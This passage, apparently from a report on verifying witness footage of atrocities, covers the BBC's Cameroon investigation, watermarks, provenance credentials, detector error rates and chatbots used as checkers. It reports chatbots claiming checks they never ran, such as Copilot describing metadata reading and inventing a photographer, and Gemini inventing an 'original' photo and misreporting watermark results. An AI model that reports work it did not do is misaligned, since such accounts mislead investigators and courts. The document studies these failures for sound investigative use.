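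Shadows can narrow the date further. If an upright object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* on level ground, the sun's elevation is the angle whose tangent is *h*/*s*. For example, when a man 1.75 metres tall casts a one-metre shadow, the sun is about 60 degrees above the horizon. The shadow's direction gives the sun's compass bearing. Once investigators know the location, they can calculate when the sun was in that position. They usually get more than one answer, because the sun follows almost the same path in late March as in mid-September, and these paths repeat every year. Shadows therefore work best when other clues have already settled the year and the season.

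Comparing recordings of the same event is another strong check if the recordings are independent. Ten accounts that repost one clip are a single source. If three people filmed from different positions, investigators can check whether the same vehicles, smoke and sounds appear in the same order in each recording. A forger would have to keep all of those consistent. Amnesty International's *Digitally dissecting atrocities* (2018) describes an investigation of a shooting at an Australian-run detention centre in Papua New Guinea in April 2017. The local police commissioner had said that soldiers fired in the air. Amnesty examined 21 images and six videos that refugees had taken near the scene. Hours after Amnesty published its findings, the commissioner conceded that some bullets had gone through the walls.

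### The killings near Zelevet, Cameroon

A 2018 investigation by the BBC's Africa Eye unit shows how these checks can be used together. It examined a video that appeared on social media on 10 July that year. In the video, men in uniform march two women and two young children, one a baby tied to its mother's back, down a dusty road, then blindfold them and shoot them 22 times. Some people online thought the killings had taken place in Cameroon and others thought Mali, and there were rumours that the gunmen were Boko Haram jihadists disguised as soldiers.

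Two days later, Cameroon's communication minister dismissed the video as "fake news". The government said that the video was filmed in Mali and that the uniforms were not those its soldiers wore in that area, according to BBC News' *Cameroon soldiers jailed for killing women and children*. It also said that its army did not carry such guns. Within 48 hours of the video going viral, Amnesty gathered evidence against the denial from the landscape, the weapons and the way the men spoke. Africa Eye then worked with Amnesty and volunteer analysts on a fuller investigation into where the killings happened, when, and who was responsible.

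The team began with the mountain ridge in the background. A source in Cameroon said it looked like a ridge in the far north of the country, and the analysts found a match on Google Earth near the town of Zelevet, as Columbia Journalism Review (2018) reports. They then slowed the video down and matched its trees, roads and buildings to satellite images. This placed the killings just outside the village of Krawa Mafa, according to *How to get started with open-source investigations*, and refuted the claim about Mali. The location alone did not show who the gunmen were.

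The BBC team first used two buildings to date the killings. One has walls in the video that were missing from a satellite image of November 2014, so the killings happened after that. The demolition of the other gave a latest possible date, but this still left a window of more than a year. The team then used the soldiers' shadows and a tool called SunCalc to calculate the sun's position, which narrowed the period to between 20 March and 5 April 2015. The BBC presented the shadows as confirming and narrowing a date it had already reached from other clues, which is the right way to use them.

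The analysts identified one of the weapons as a Zastava M21, a Serbian-made rifle that part of the Cameroonian army uses. Photographs on Facebook showed soldiers in the region wearing the same camouflage pattern as the gunmen. These findings refuted two more of the government's objections, but they were weaker evidence of guilt, because a rebel can capture a rifle and put on a uniform. Identifying individuals provided stronger evidence. A name spoken in the video matched a Facebook profile, and the BBC eventually named three men as the shooters. The Intercept (2018) reports that all three were on the government's own list of soldiers arrested over the killings.

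A detector would have helped little here. Even if it had correctly found that the video was real camera footage, the government could still have said that it was filmed in Mali and that the gunmen were not its soldiers. Rebutting either objection required evidence about a place, a uniform or a rifle.

The BBC published its findings on 24 September 2018, but the government had already changed its position. On 10 August, the government announced the arrest of seven soldiers as a second video of executions surfaced. Columbia Journalism Review therefore does not credit the BBC with the reversal. Amnesty's earlier work may have contributed, and the second video probably added to the pressure.

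In September 2020, a military court in the capital, Yaoundé, sentenced four of the soldiers to ten years in prison for carrying out or being complicit in the killings. It gave a fifth two years for filming and sharing the footage, and acquitted the other two. The trial was closed to the public. Ilaria Allegrozzi of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the case at Amnesty, told The Intercept (2020) that this limited its value in setting standards for accountability. It also means that lawyers can learn little from the case about how judges assess a geolocation. Verification did not guarantee a prosecution. In August 2018, The Intercept had published footage of another massacre by Cameroonian troops, with about a dozen victims, and more than two years later there was no sign of an investigation.

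### Time, missing images and bias

The Cameroon investigation took three months, according to Poynter (2018). Much of the software was free, and Benjamin Strick, a web developer who helped to locate the killings, did this kind of work unpaid in his spare time. Few videos will attract that much expert attention. Even at an hour each, checking the Syrian Archive's 3.5 million videos would take one analyst about 1,750 years of full-time work.

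News organisations have even less time. The reporter Gisela Pérez de Acha argues in PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* that a formal chain of custody is an unreasonable demand on someone working to a deadline. (OSINT, or open source intelligence, is research using publicly available material.) Her point is fair, but it leaves a problem for investigators, who may depend on a journalist's copy after the original has disappeared.

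Geolocation also needs something to compare the recording with. A video shot indoors or in darkness may contain no landmarks. In Myanmar, the army had razed many Rohingya villages and the government had begun building military bases on some of the sites. Google Maps used official place names that often differed from the Rohingya ones. Hamilton and Okeowo report that even archivists born in these villages had trouble finding them on a digital map. The archive solved the problem by asking people who remembered where the villages had stood to go there and send back coordinates.

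Such visits are valuable even when good satellite images exist. In 2017, analysts from Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, located one of the Libyan execution sites in the al-Werfalli case and noticed what looked like bloodstains in a satellite image. Pérez de Acha would treat the stains as a lead until a witness or a test on the ground confirmed they were blood.

Investigators can also see what they expect to see. The tip about northern Cameroon saved the BBC's team a lot of searching, but a tip can lead analysts to accept a loose match. As a precaution, a second analyst can look for features that don't fit. OHCHR recommends testing more than one theory of a case and recording exonerating as well as incriminating information.

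Checking each video carefully will not correct a bias in what people film and post. An investigation built mainly on online video may miss sexual violence, for example, because these crimes often happen in private and women who share a phone with male relatives may avoid discussing them on it.

### Who has the skills to verify

Hamilton and Okeowo's main criticism is that people in affected communities created user-generated evidence, but making it acceptable to international courts moved expertise towards well-funded institutions in Europe and North America. As a result, the people who film abuses have less control over the evidence and may be unable to defend it themselves. In Nigeria, CNN investigated the Lekki shooting and linked bullet casings at the scene to weapons that the Nigerian military commonly used. Rinu Oduala, one of the activists, said she wished the protesters had built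 stronger ties with international fact-checkers beforehand.

The two authors expect AI to make this worse if distant experts also develop and control the new verification tools. They would start by asking each community what it needs. Sometimes it will need technology that can satisfy a court in The Hague, but more often it will need basic skills such as reverse image searching, in a language people speak. Some communities told them that AI-generated visualisations would only make audiences more suspicious of their evidence.

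The Cameroon case partly supports this criticism. Foreign broadcasters and volunteers did much of the analysis, but they needed a source in the country to tell them where to look. Training local groups cannot fully replace outside help, because a government can intimidate a local activist more easily than a foreign broadcaster. A reasonable aim is for local groups to be able to do the routine checks themselves and call on outsiders for the rest. The lawyers in the Congolese trial worked towards this by choosing cheap, simple methods for their courtroom video so that local groups could reuse them.

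## Choosing a tool and reading its answer

Landmarks and shadows are little help in verifying a video shot in a dark cell, and an anonymous clip may have lost its metadata. An investigator may reasonably turn to software in such cases. But detectors, watermark readers, provenance checks and chatbots help with different questions, so the investigator needs to know what is in dispute before choosing one.

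### Detectors

To build a detector, a developer trains a model to distinguish many files known to come from cameras from many known to come from AI generators. The model learns from these examples which differences to use. It may use differences in fine noise, because camera sensors and image generators leave different patterns, or something accidental, such as the camera photos in the collection being mostly smaller files. When a user uploads a new file, the model compares the file's statistical traces with what it learned and produces a score, and the tool labels any file above a chosen threshold as likely AI.

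A detector score of 0.9 means that, by the model's measure, the file looks much more like the AI-made training files than the camera-made ones. It does not mean there is a 90% chance the file is fake, because that chance also depends on how common fakes are among files of that kind and how often the detector gives real ones a similar score. A shaky night video that a messaging app has compressed several times may look like nothing in either training group, but the detector will still give it a score.

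A high score is a reason to examine the file more closely, while a low score means only that the detector did not find the traces it was trained to find. For example, when asked about a disputed photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell, Matthew Stamm, who researches multimedia forensics at Drexel University, said that his lab's technique "did not find evidence that the image is AI generated" (PolitiFact, *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, 2026). A court could accept that statement as it stands, but the test would not support the claim that "the image is real".

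Light editing can mislead a detector. When NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested several commercial detectors, Hive classified an authentic café video as AI-generated. Someone had apparently applied a filter or a small edit that blurred the background. NewsGuard confirmed that the video was authentic by comparing it with other pictures of the café, much as an investigator would. It also tested the detectors on images altered with AI. ScamAI was the most likely to flag images with only cosmetic changes, while Sightengine was the most likely to classify images as real when the changes altered their meaning. Changes in meaning matter far more for evidence, but a single score does not distinguish them from cosmetic ones.

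### Watermark readers

A watermark reader looks for a signal that somebody added on purpose. The main example is SynthID, which Google announced in August 2023. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for pictures, which consists of two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it.

After the generator produces a picture *x*, the encoder slightly changes it into a marked picture *f*(*x*). The perceptual distance between the two, *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)), must stay below a limit *ε* so that people do not notice the difference. The decoder is trained to give marked pictures a high number and unmarked pictures a low one, and it reports a mark if the number exceeds a threshold *κ*.

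During training, the developers also resize, crop and compress the pictures so that the decoder learns to find the mark in altered copies. They then choose *κ* to keep false alarms on unmarked pictures at a low target rate. A watermark result is therefore statistical too, even if a website presents it as a plain yes or no.

The developers have to balance the mark's strength against its visibility, because a stronger mark survives more changes but is easier to see. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that very simple pictures may not have enough detail to carry a mark, and that a small edit may not leave a mark the decoder can detect.

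If a watermark reader finds a mark, the file probably passed through a tool that adds such marks. OpenAI, which puts SynthID in its images and audio, warns that the mark does not show how much of the content its software generated or edited. The mark also doesn't identify who made the file or establish that the caption is true.

Finding no mark proves much less. Software without SynthID may have made the picture, or a company's tool may have made it before the company adopted SynthID. Heavy cropping or compression may also have destroyed the mark. The EBU, Europe's association of public broadcasters, says that SynthID may not work well on very compressed files, which are common among witness videos. Google states on its help page that if no SynthID mark is detected, its AI did not create or edit the picture, but it also states there that a mark may not be detectable after many alterations.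 An investigator should rely on the second, more cautious statement.

Google opened a public website for checking SynthID on 7 October 2026. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as a way to identify content made with AI tools from Google or its partners, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, uploaded a fake picture made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The site found no SynthID. Its result rated a partner's AI as an unlikely source but included a warning that the picture might come from a non-partner's AI. That answer was right, but a hurried user could easily take it to mean the picture was real.

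Determined people can also defeat these tools. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could. An attacker might remove a mark from a fake or add one to a genuine picture, and can design fakes to get past detectors. This matters more in atrocity cases than in most others, because a government accused of a massacre may have the motive and the technical staff to do it.

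### Provenance credentials

Most provenance credentials follow Content Credentials, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or program that supports the standard records what it did, such as taking a photo or cropping it. It adds a hash of the content and signs the record with a secret key. If the next program also supports the standard, it adds and signs its own entry. To check the credential, software recomputes the hash, tests the signatures and displays the history with the names of the companies that signed it.

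A valid credential shows that the named companies' products recorded the file's history and that nobody has since changed the file without updating the record. An investigator can learn much more from it than from a watermark, including which tool processed the file and when. The credential's value depends on whether the signing device or program recorded the facts accurately, and like any digital signature, it does not rule out a staged scene.

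A genuine file can have an invalid credential. Google lists three common causes. Someone may have changed the file without properly updating its history, the checking software may not support the credential's version or source, or a bug may have produced a record that the software cannot read. Even a change may be innocent, since someone may have edited a photo in a program that does not support credentials. Gemini, Google's chatbot, cannot check credentials stored separately from the file.

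Most conflict footage has no credential. The filming device may not have created one, or a screenshot or file conversion may have removed it. Because credentials can be removed, OpenAI adds both a credential and a watermark to its images. The watermark holds less information but is more likely to survive copying. A witness's phone footage will often have neither, so a missing credential should not count against it.

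### General chatbots

A general chatbot converts an image and a question into numbers, then writes a reply by repeatedly choosing words that are likely to come next. It can discuss lighting, hands and shadows fluently without running any forensic test. Some chatbots can also send the file to a separate tool and report the result. Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini would check for SynthID and also "use its own reasoning" to give more context. The user may then get the tool's measurement and the chatbot's guess in the same paragraph.

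Novak tested Gemini with an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly identified the picture as AI-generated or edited, but its answer added that the original photograph, without Grimace, had been taken in March 2024 at a golf club in Florida. Novak could find no such photograph, and the link Gemini provided led to something else. If a tool invented an "original" for a photograph of a massacre, someone who wanted to deny the killings could cite the false date and place.

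Chatbots also make mistakes about wars. In a trial by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, they made 39 major errors in five months, including wrongly placing footage in Iran or Israel. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reports that the AI summaries in Google's image search failed on at least ten misleading clips the charity had already fact-checked. Some of the clips supposedly showed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

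A chatbot can still suggest a street name to search for or a uniform to look up. If its answer mentions a watermark, the investigator should repeat the check with a stand-alone watermark reader and save that result. The chatbot's own opinion that a picture "looks real" or "looks generated" is at most a lead.

### SynthID's record in 2026

SynthID worked well on a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell, who had gone into hospital in June 2026 and had hardly been seen in public since. On 7 July, an account on X posted a picture that seemed to show him on life support. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, ran it through OpenAI's verification tool, which found a SynthID watermark. *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes also found one, even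 though people had been sharing the picture as screenshots.

The watermark was strong evidence that an OpenAI tool had processed the picture, but it could not show whether the tool had invented the scene or edited a real photograph. Payne therefore looked for other signs and found that the tubes did not clearly connect to anything, the machines were distorted, and no credible news outlet had reported the scene. The choice of detection tool also mattered because, according to Google's help page, Gemini recognises only content from Google's own AI tools. A check with Gemini could therefore have missed the watermark that OpenAI's tool found.

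A few days later, on 12 July, McConnell's office released a photograph of the senator in a rehabilitation centre. Some people called it AI-generated, while others said it dated from 2023. Grok described it to users as "the exact same one" from McConnell's recovery in April 2023. PolitiFact checked it with the OpenAI and Google tools, and neither found a signal.

Those results alone would have been weak evidence that the photograph was authentic, because many generators leave no mark that either tool can read. Stamm and another forensic expert, Hany Farid, found no sign of AI generation, and PolitiFact found no earlier copy online. The best evidence against the claim about 2023 was the newspaper in McConnell's hand, which was consistent with that day's sports page in *The Washington Post* and could be checked without AI.

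SynthID had done much worse in January. The White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (The Intercept, 2026) describes what happened when Intercept reporters asked Gemini to check the White House picture for SynthID.

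Gemini's first answer was that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the picture. The Intercept published a story reporting this. When its reporters tried again a few hours later, Gemini's answer did not mention SynthID. It described the picture as an authentic photograph and Levy Armstrong as looking stoic. In a third test, less than an hour after that, the answer was that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google's AI.

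Google said it could not reproduce the first result. The Intercept supplied the files but had not kept the exact wording of its question. At the time, ordinary users had no easy way to run the SynthID reader except through Gemini, so the reporters could not tell whether the first check had reported a watermark that was absent or the third had missed one that was present. Neither error would have made the picture genuine. The White House did not dispute that it had been altered, and Levy Armstrong had not cried, according to her lawyer, who was at the arrest.

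In July the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a reproducible fault in Gemini's check for SynthID watermarks. In *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, Schenk describes opening four chats and uploading a different file to each: an AI-generated picture, a real photo, an AI-generated video and a real video. Schenk asked whether each file had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded a second file to each chat and asked again. Every time, Gemini repeated the first file's result. It therefore reported a genuine video uploaded after a fake one as watermarked, and a fake uploaded after a genuine one as unwatermarked.

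Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm this. Schenk suspected that the fault came from building the reader into a chatbot, which seems likely because Gemini was repeating an earlier answer instead of reporting on the new file. The same fault does not obviously explain the January results, when Gemini gave different answers about different files in one chat. Even a reader that works well can mislead users if the chatbot misreports its result.

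In October, two weeks after the public website opened, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's SynthID detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

The update suggests Google accepted that something needed to change. But the politicians' denials do not prove that no AI was involved, because someone who posts a picture may not know what a phone, an app or a press officer did to it. Investigators who relied on the detector before the update should recheck the files they tested, because it may now give a different answer.

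### Why "made or edited with AI" is a poor category

The label "made or edited with AI" covers both fabrication, which creates a picture of an event that never took place in front of a camera, and AI editing, which changes a real recording. According to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, Google told the organisation that a SynthID mark cannot show whether AI created a new image or modified an existing one. OpenAI says the same about the marks in its images.

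Many people edit photos with AI without thinking of it as editing. A phone may merge several exposures, reduce noise and sharpen faces before its owner sees the picture. An app may use AI to straighten or crop it. An activist may ask a chatbot to brighten a photo taken at night. Any of these steps can leave traces that a detector may flag as AI, and some tools will add a watermark, even when the photo shows real bodies.

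*Google's AI Blunder and Fresh Blood for MFT* (heise online, 2026) reports that SynthID flagged a photograph by the German photojournalist Georg Berg as AI-generated after he edited it in Adobe Lightroom. The photo shows four elderly men in traditional Swiss clothes, and Berg had used masks to separate them from the background. Its Content Credentials recorded its origin and his edits, and Adobe's software recognised it as human work.

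Berg suggested that the clean edges of the masks had created statistical patterns that the detector wrongly identified as its own mark, which is plausible but unproven. In a February report to Google, Berg (2026) called this a systemic problem and warned that it would affect carefully edited journalism more than raw snapshots. Google replied "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" within about a minute. The speed suggests that the reply was automated, so it is poor evidence of what Google's engineers thought. The credential would be more useful to a court than the flag because it lists specific edits that a lawyer can ask about.

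However, AI software that sharpens a blurred image may fill in details that the camera never recorded. Suppose a prosecutor has a dark photo of soldiers standing over prisoners that someone has brightened and sharpened with AI. The photo may still be good evidence that there were prisoners and armed men. But if a unit badge became legible only after sharpening, the software may have invented the lettering. The prosecutor would need the unedited file or another source for the badge before using it to identify the unit.

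The same reasoning applies to the White House picture. It showed a real arrest, but the tears were false. An edit matters only if it changes a detail that someone is relying on. The number missing from the Russian soldier's photograph would have mattered only if investigators had been trying to identify the tank.

If a tool reports that a file was "made or edited with AI", the investigator should try to find out what was edited, ideally by asking the person who filmed it for the original file and comparing the two. Gemini can identify which portion of a video contains the watermark, although the mark may not run all the way through it. If no original exists, the investigator can compare the disputed detail with other recordings of the event. A report should state only what the tool found, for example that OpenAI's tool detected a SynthID watermark in the file. That result doesn't establish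 that the whole video was made with AI.

### Matching the tool to the question

When someone claims that AI generated a video, an investigator can first look for a credential and a watermark, because finding either one can point to a particular company's tool. If neither turns up, a detector may help, preferably with an examiner who can explain its result. If the dispute is about the place or date, geolocation and chronolocation are better suited.

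The earliest copy available is the best one to test. OpenAI advises users to upload one file at a time and to avoid cropping or converting an image first. Usage limits also affect the choice of tool. Gemini accepts only videos shorter than 90 seconds and allows roughly ten video checks a day, which might be enough for one disputed clip but not for sorting an archive. OpenAI offers a service for automated checks and may raise its limits for newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers.

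Uploading a recording also gives a copy to a company. OpenAI says it does not store files submitted for verification unless the law requires it. If a witness would be in danger were the recording to become known, the investigator should consider whether the test is worth even that risk.

| Tool | Question answered | Inference allowed from a positive result | Inference allowed from a negative result |
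|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Does the file resemble the AI-made or AI-altered media in its training data? | The file has traces that call for closer examination; they may come from ordinary editing | The detector did not find the traces it was trained to find; the file may still be fake |
| Watermark reader | Does the file contain a mark that this reader recognises? | A participating tool probably generated or edited at least part of the file | The reader found no mark it knows; another tool may have made the file, or the mark may be lost |
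| Provenance check | Does the file have a valid signed history? | The named products recorded this history; the scene and caption still need verification | None about authenticity if the credential is missing; if it is invalid, the cause needs investigating |
| General chatbot | What reply does the model produce about this image? | A lead at most; any tool result it mentions needs repeating in the tool itself | The same; "I see no sign of AI" is not a forensic finding |

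## Testing how often the tools are wrong

An investigator needs to know two error rates for a detector: how often it flags authentic files as fake (false debunks) and how often it passes fabricated ones (missed fakes). A single accuracy figure, such as the 98% a company might advertise, doesn't separate the two, and a tool can do well on one and terribly on the other. Both rates also depend on the test files, and none of the tests below consisted of witnesses' phone footage of atrocities.

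### People and AI models judging evidence photographs

The test closest to a legal setting concerns civil disputes. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 authentic photographs of things like damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They left out polished studio shots and kept pictures with motion blur or poor framing. An AI model described each photograph, and six image generators each made a picture from the description, producing 1,200 fakes. The researchers asked 136 adults without forensic training to judge ten real and ten fake pictures each, and told them that some might be AI-generated. Four multimodal models (AI models that accept images as well as text) judged all 1,400 pictures in the set, which is called SLED-1400.

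People rejected 35.8% of the authentic photographs and accepted 34.6% of the fakes. On pictures from the two best generators, they did no better than chance. They did worst on authentic receipts, rejecting 51%, often citing creases, warped paper or uneven text, which real receipts also have. Someone running for cover may film a tilted, blurred video, and a suspicious viewer could mistake those flaws for signs of AI.

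Training can help people spot generated images, but it may also make them distrust real ones. According to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a 30-minute course made intelligence analysts better at telling real images from generated ones. In an earlier study by other researchers, trained participants caught more fakes but also rejected more real images.

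The four models made very different errors from the people. In 800 judgments of authentic photographs, they never called one fake. But Gemini 3 Flash, the best of them, missed 42% of the fakes, and GPT-5.1 missed 68%. On pictures from the hardest generator, the four missed 94% on average. Three older detectors built for this task missed between 91% and 100% of all the fakes, though they flagged at most 2.5% of the authentic photographs.

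A verdict of "real" from any of these models was weak evidence, because each model also gave it to at least 42% of the fakes. Their verdicts of "fake" were always right in this test, but they may not be as reliable elsewhere. The authentic photographs came from public datasets and web searches, so the models may have seen some in training. Chatbots in other tests have called authentic news photographs fake.

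The models' stated confidence was misleading too. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave a confidence of five out of seven, but only 29% of the time when it gave seven. Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All four missed the same 39% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent.

People and models often misjudged different images. On 19% of the images, most people were right and most of the models were wrong, while on 10% the reverse was true. Both groups were wrong on 15%. All four models accepted a generated picture of burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes, but one participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. For atrocity footage, the people most likely to notice something implausible are those who know the place, such as the archivists who could tell apart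 two Rohingya village tracts with similar names.

SLED-1400 contains no video and no pictures of crime scenes or injuries, and the researchers did not send the files through messaging apps. They expected new models to change the exact figures within weeks. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, but image generators have also improved.

### Detectors on files from social media

Until recently, researchers mostly tested detectors on fakes they had made themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses files that people reported as suspicious during 2024, on social media or to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. The team labelled each file by looking for its original source, reading fact-checks and examining it for signs of AI.

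Detectors can be compared by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic file. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Three open-source video detectors had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.96 on older test sets, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on the new files.

Commercial tools did better. The best one for images missed 29% of the fakes, and its other published figures imply that it flagged only about 1% of the authentic images as fake. The best one for video missed 23% of the fakes, and its figures imply that it flagged about a fifth of the authentic videos as fake. A detector that wrongly flags that many authentic videos would be dangerous to use for screening witness videos.

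Some of the open-source tools' poor results came from bad tuning. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that one open-source method, with adjusted settings, reached 81% accuracy on images from the same benchmark, compared with 82% for the best commercial tool. This is useful to investigators, who can run open-source software on their own computers without uploading a witness's file to a company.

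Chandra and colleagues removed images and videos without a realistic human face from Deepfake-Eval-2024, so the benchmark doesn't measure how detectors perform on scenes that matter in atrocity work, such as a burned village, a mass grave or a missile strike filmed from a distance.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested tools on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and disputed recordings, most of them from the United States. They ran the commercial tools in September 2025. They published accuracy and the share of fakes each tool missed, from which one can work out that each set had 32 authentic items and roughly how many of those a tool flagged. AI or Not flagged about 19 of the 32 authentic videos. Hive flagged about three but missed 93 of the 141 fakes. (The article describes Hive's 66% error rate as real videos misclassified as fake,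 but the numbers only add up if it is the share of fakes that Hive missed.)

A single accuracy figure is a poor guide to a tool's reliability. In the same video test, software that labelled every file fake would have been right 82% of the time, more often than any of the three commercial tools, but it would also have rejected every authentic video.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 commercial tools, chatbots and open-source detectors on 79 fake and 21 authentic images chosen to be difficult. The best tool overall, Neural Defend, missed one fake and flagged three authentic images as fake. The third most accurate, an open-source detector, caught all the fakes but also flagged 19 of the 21 authentic images. GLM-5.2, a general model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, flagged all 21.

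The NewsGuard investigation that looked at the authentic café video also tested detectors on war photographs. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, gave five detectors 15 authentic images of the US–Iran war, mostly from news agencies and newspapers. ScamAI flagged six as AI-generated and ZeroGPT flagged three. The reporters then used AI to change what each image showed, for example by making a ship appear to sink. ZeroGPT missed one of these altered images and ScamAI missed three.

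Several tools appear in more than one of these tests, which makes it possible to see how much their error rates vary.

| Tool | Test | Files | False debunks | Missed fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | Lin and colleagues | Political images | About 1 of 32 | 37 of 200 |
| Hive | Lin and colleagues | Political videos | About 3 of 32 | 93 of 141 |
| Hive | Deshmukh and colleagues | Difficult, mostly tiny images | 0 of 21 | 55 of 79 |
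| Hive | Blachez and colleagues | War photographs | 0 of 15 | 4 or 6 of 15 (the article gives both) |
| AI or Not | Lin and colleagues | Political images | About 1 of 32 | 24 of 200 |
| AI or Not | Lin and colleagues | Political videos | About 19 of 32 | 24 of 141 |
| AI or Not | Blachez and colleagues | War photographs | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Reality Defender | Lin and colleagues | Political images | About 4 of 32 | 11 of 199 |
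| Reality Defender | Deshmukh and colleagues | Difficult, mostly tiny images | 2 of 21 | 13 of 79 |
| Sightengine | Deshmukh and colleagues | Difficult, mostly tiny images | 0 of 21 | 59 of 79 |
| Sightengine | Blachez and colleagues | War photographs | 0 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

Hive and Sightengine rarely flagged authentic images, which makes them safer for sorting an archive. But they often missed fakes, so their failure to flag a file is weak evidence that it is real. AI or Not did well on images but flagged more than half of the authentic videos, so a tool that works on photographs may not work on video. The samples of authentic files are very small, so the true rates could be quite different.

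The war photographs were probably easier to judge than most witness material because most came from professionals. Even so, at least one of the five tools disagreed with the others on 35 of NewsGuard's 45 images. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, which reports tests of more than a dozen tools, also recommends supporting any result with other research.

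### Chatbots on war and other news

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, people on X could ask Grok about a post by tagging the chatbot in a reply. DFRLab, a research group that investigates online disinformation, reports in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* that Grok published about 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June. DFRLab used another AI model to identify the posts about the conflict and found nearly 130,000. Almost half of the posts about the conflict dealt with misinformation and verification.

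The 130,000 posts show how often people used Grok for this, but DFRLab did not check them all for errors. It calculated the error rate from Grok's 312 replies about one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which had more than 6.8 million views. Before other users attached a correction to the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv airport. Including replies that named a different airport, 34% accepted the damage as real. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

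These errors were all missed fakes, and because they concern one video, the 31% is not Grok's general error rate. But Grok's replies contradicted each other, so a single answer from a chatbot is poor evidence of what it would answer next time. Once the correction appeared, Grok cited it 67 times. Its answers improved because people had checked the video, and an investigator could have read their correction directly.

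Full Fact's 2026 trial covered more subjects. Starting in February, Full Fact staff asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and again afterwards. Most of the 39 major errors were missed fakes or wrong descriptions of real footage. For example, Grok and a Gemini model accepted a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real.

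In one clear false debunk on the list, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact published its article. Someone had shared the footage with a false caption, so the right answer was "real, but from another event".

Full Fact did not publish the total number of answers, so its 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. OpenAI objected to Full Fact's use of a developer connection instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and of links to posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website correctly debunked the same claims. These are fair objections to judging the consumer products by these results, but an investigator who uses a developer connection to link a chatbot to an archive could face the same errors.

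In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven chatbots on ten authentic photographs by agency photojournalists and reported the results in the Columbia Journalism Review article *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. The researchers asked whether each photograph was real, who took it, and where and when. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly gave the place, date and photographer. Every chatbot called at least one authentic photograph AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high model did so with six. Some chatbots gave different verdicts on a downloaded photograph and a screenshot of it.

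One of GPT-5's mistakes helps explain why these results differ so much from those for SLED-1400. GPT-5 judged a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza to be AI-generated because its search did not find the picture in reputable news outlets. The SLED-1400 models judged only the image itself. The chatbots and prompts also differed, so searching may not be the only reason. But a search of news outlets would never find a witness's unpublished video, so a chatbot reasoning this way could reject the video as AI-generated.

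Chatbots can also report checks they haven't made. Given a screenshot of a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot described reading metadata, searching copyright records and modelling the position of the sun. Its answer was that John Smith had taken the photograph at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The screenshot had no such metadata. A lawyer who received this report without the photograph might find it more convincing than an answer of "don't know".

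### What makes conflict footage harder

Footage from a war zone often reaches an investigator after several people have compressed, trimmed and reposted it. It may be dark, shaky and only a few seconds long, with speech in a language that few detectors were trained on. Researchers have tested detectors on some of these problems separately, but not on all of them.

Compression and blur have the clearest effects on the tools' accuracy. Many image generators first create a picture in a compact form, then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, studied a detector that converts a picture to this compact form and decodes it again. A generated picture should change less than a photograph because it has already been through such a decoder. On one standard test set, a version trained without any generated images caught 87.5% of the fakes with a threshold meant to flag 5%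 of real photographs.

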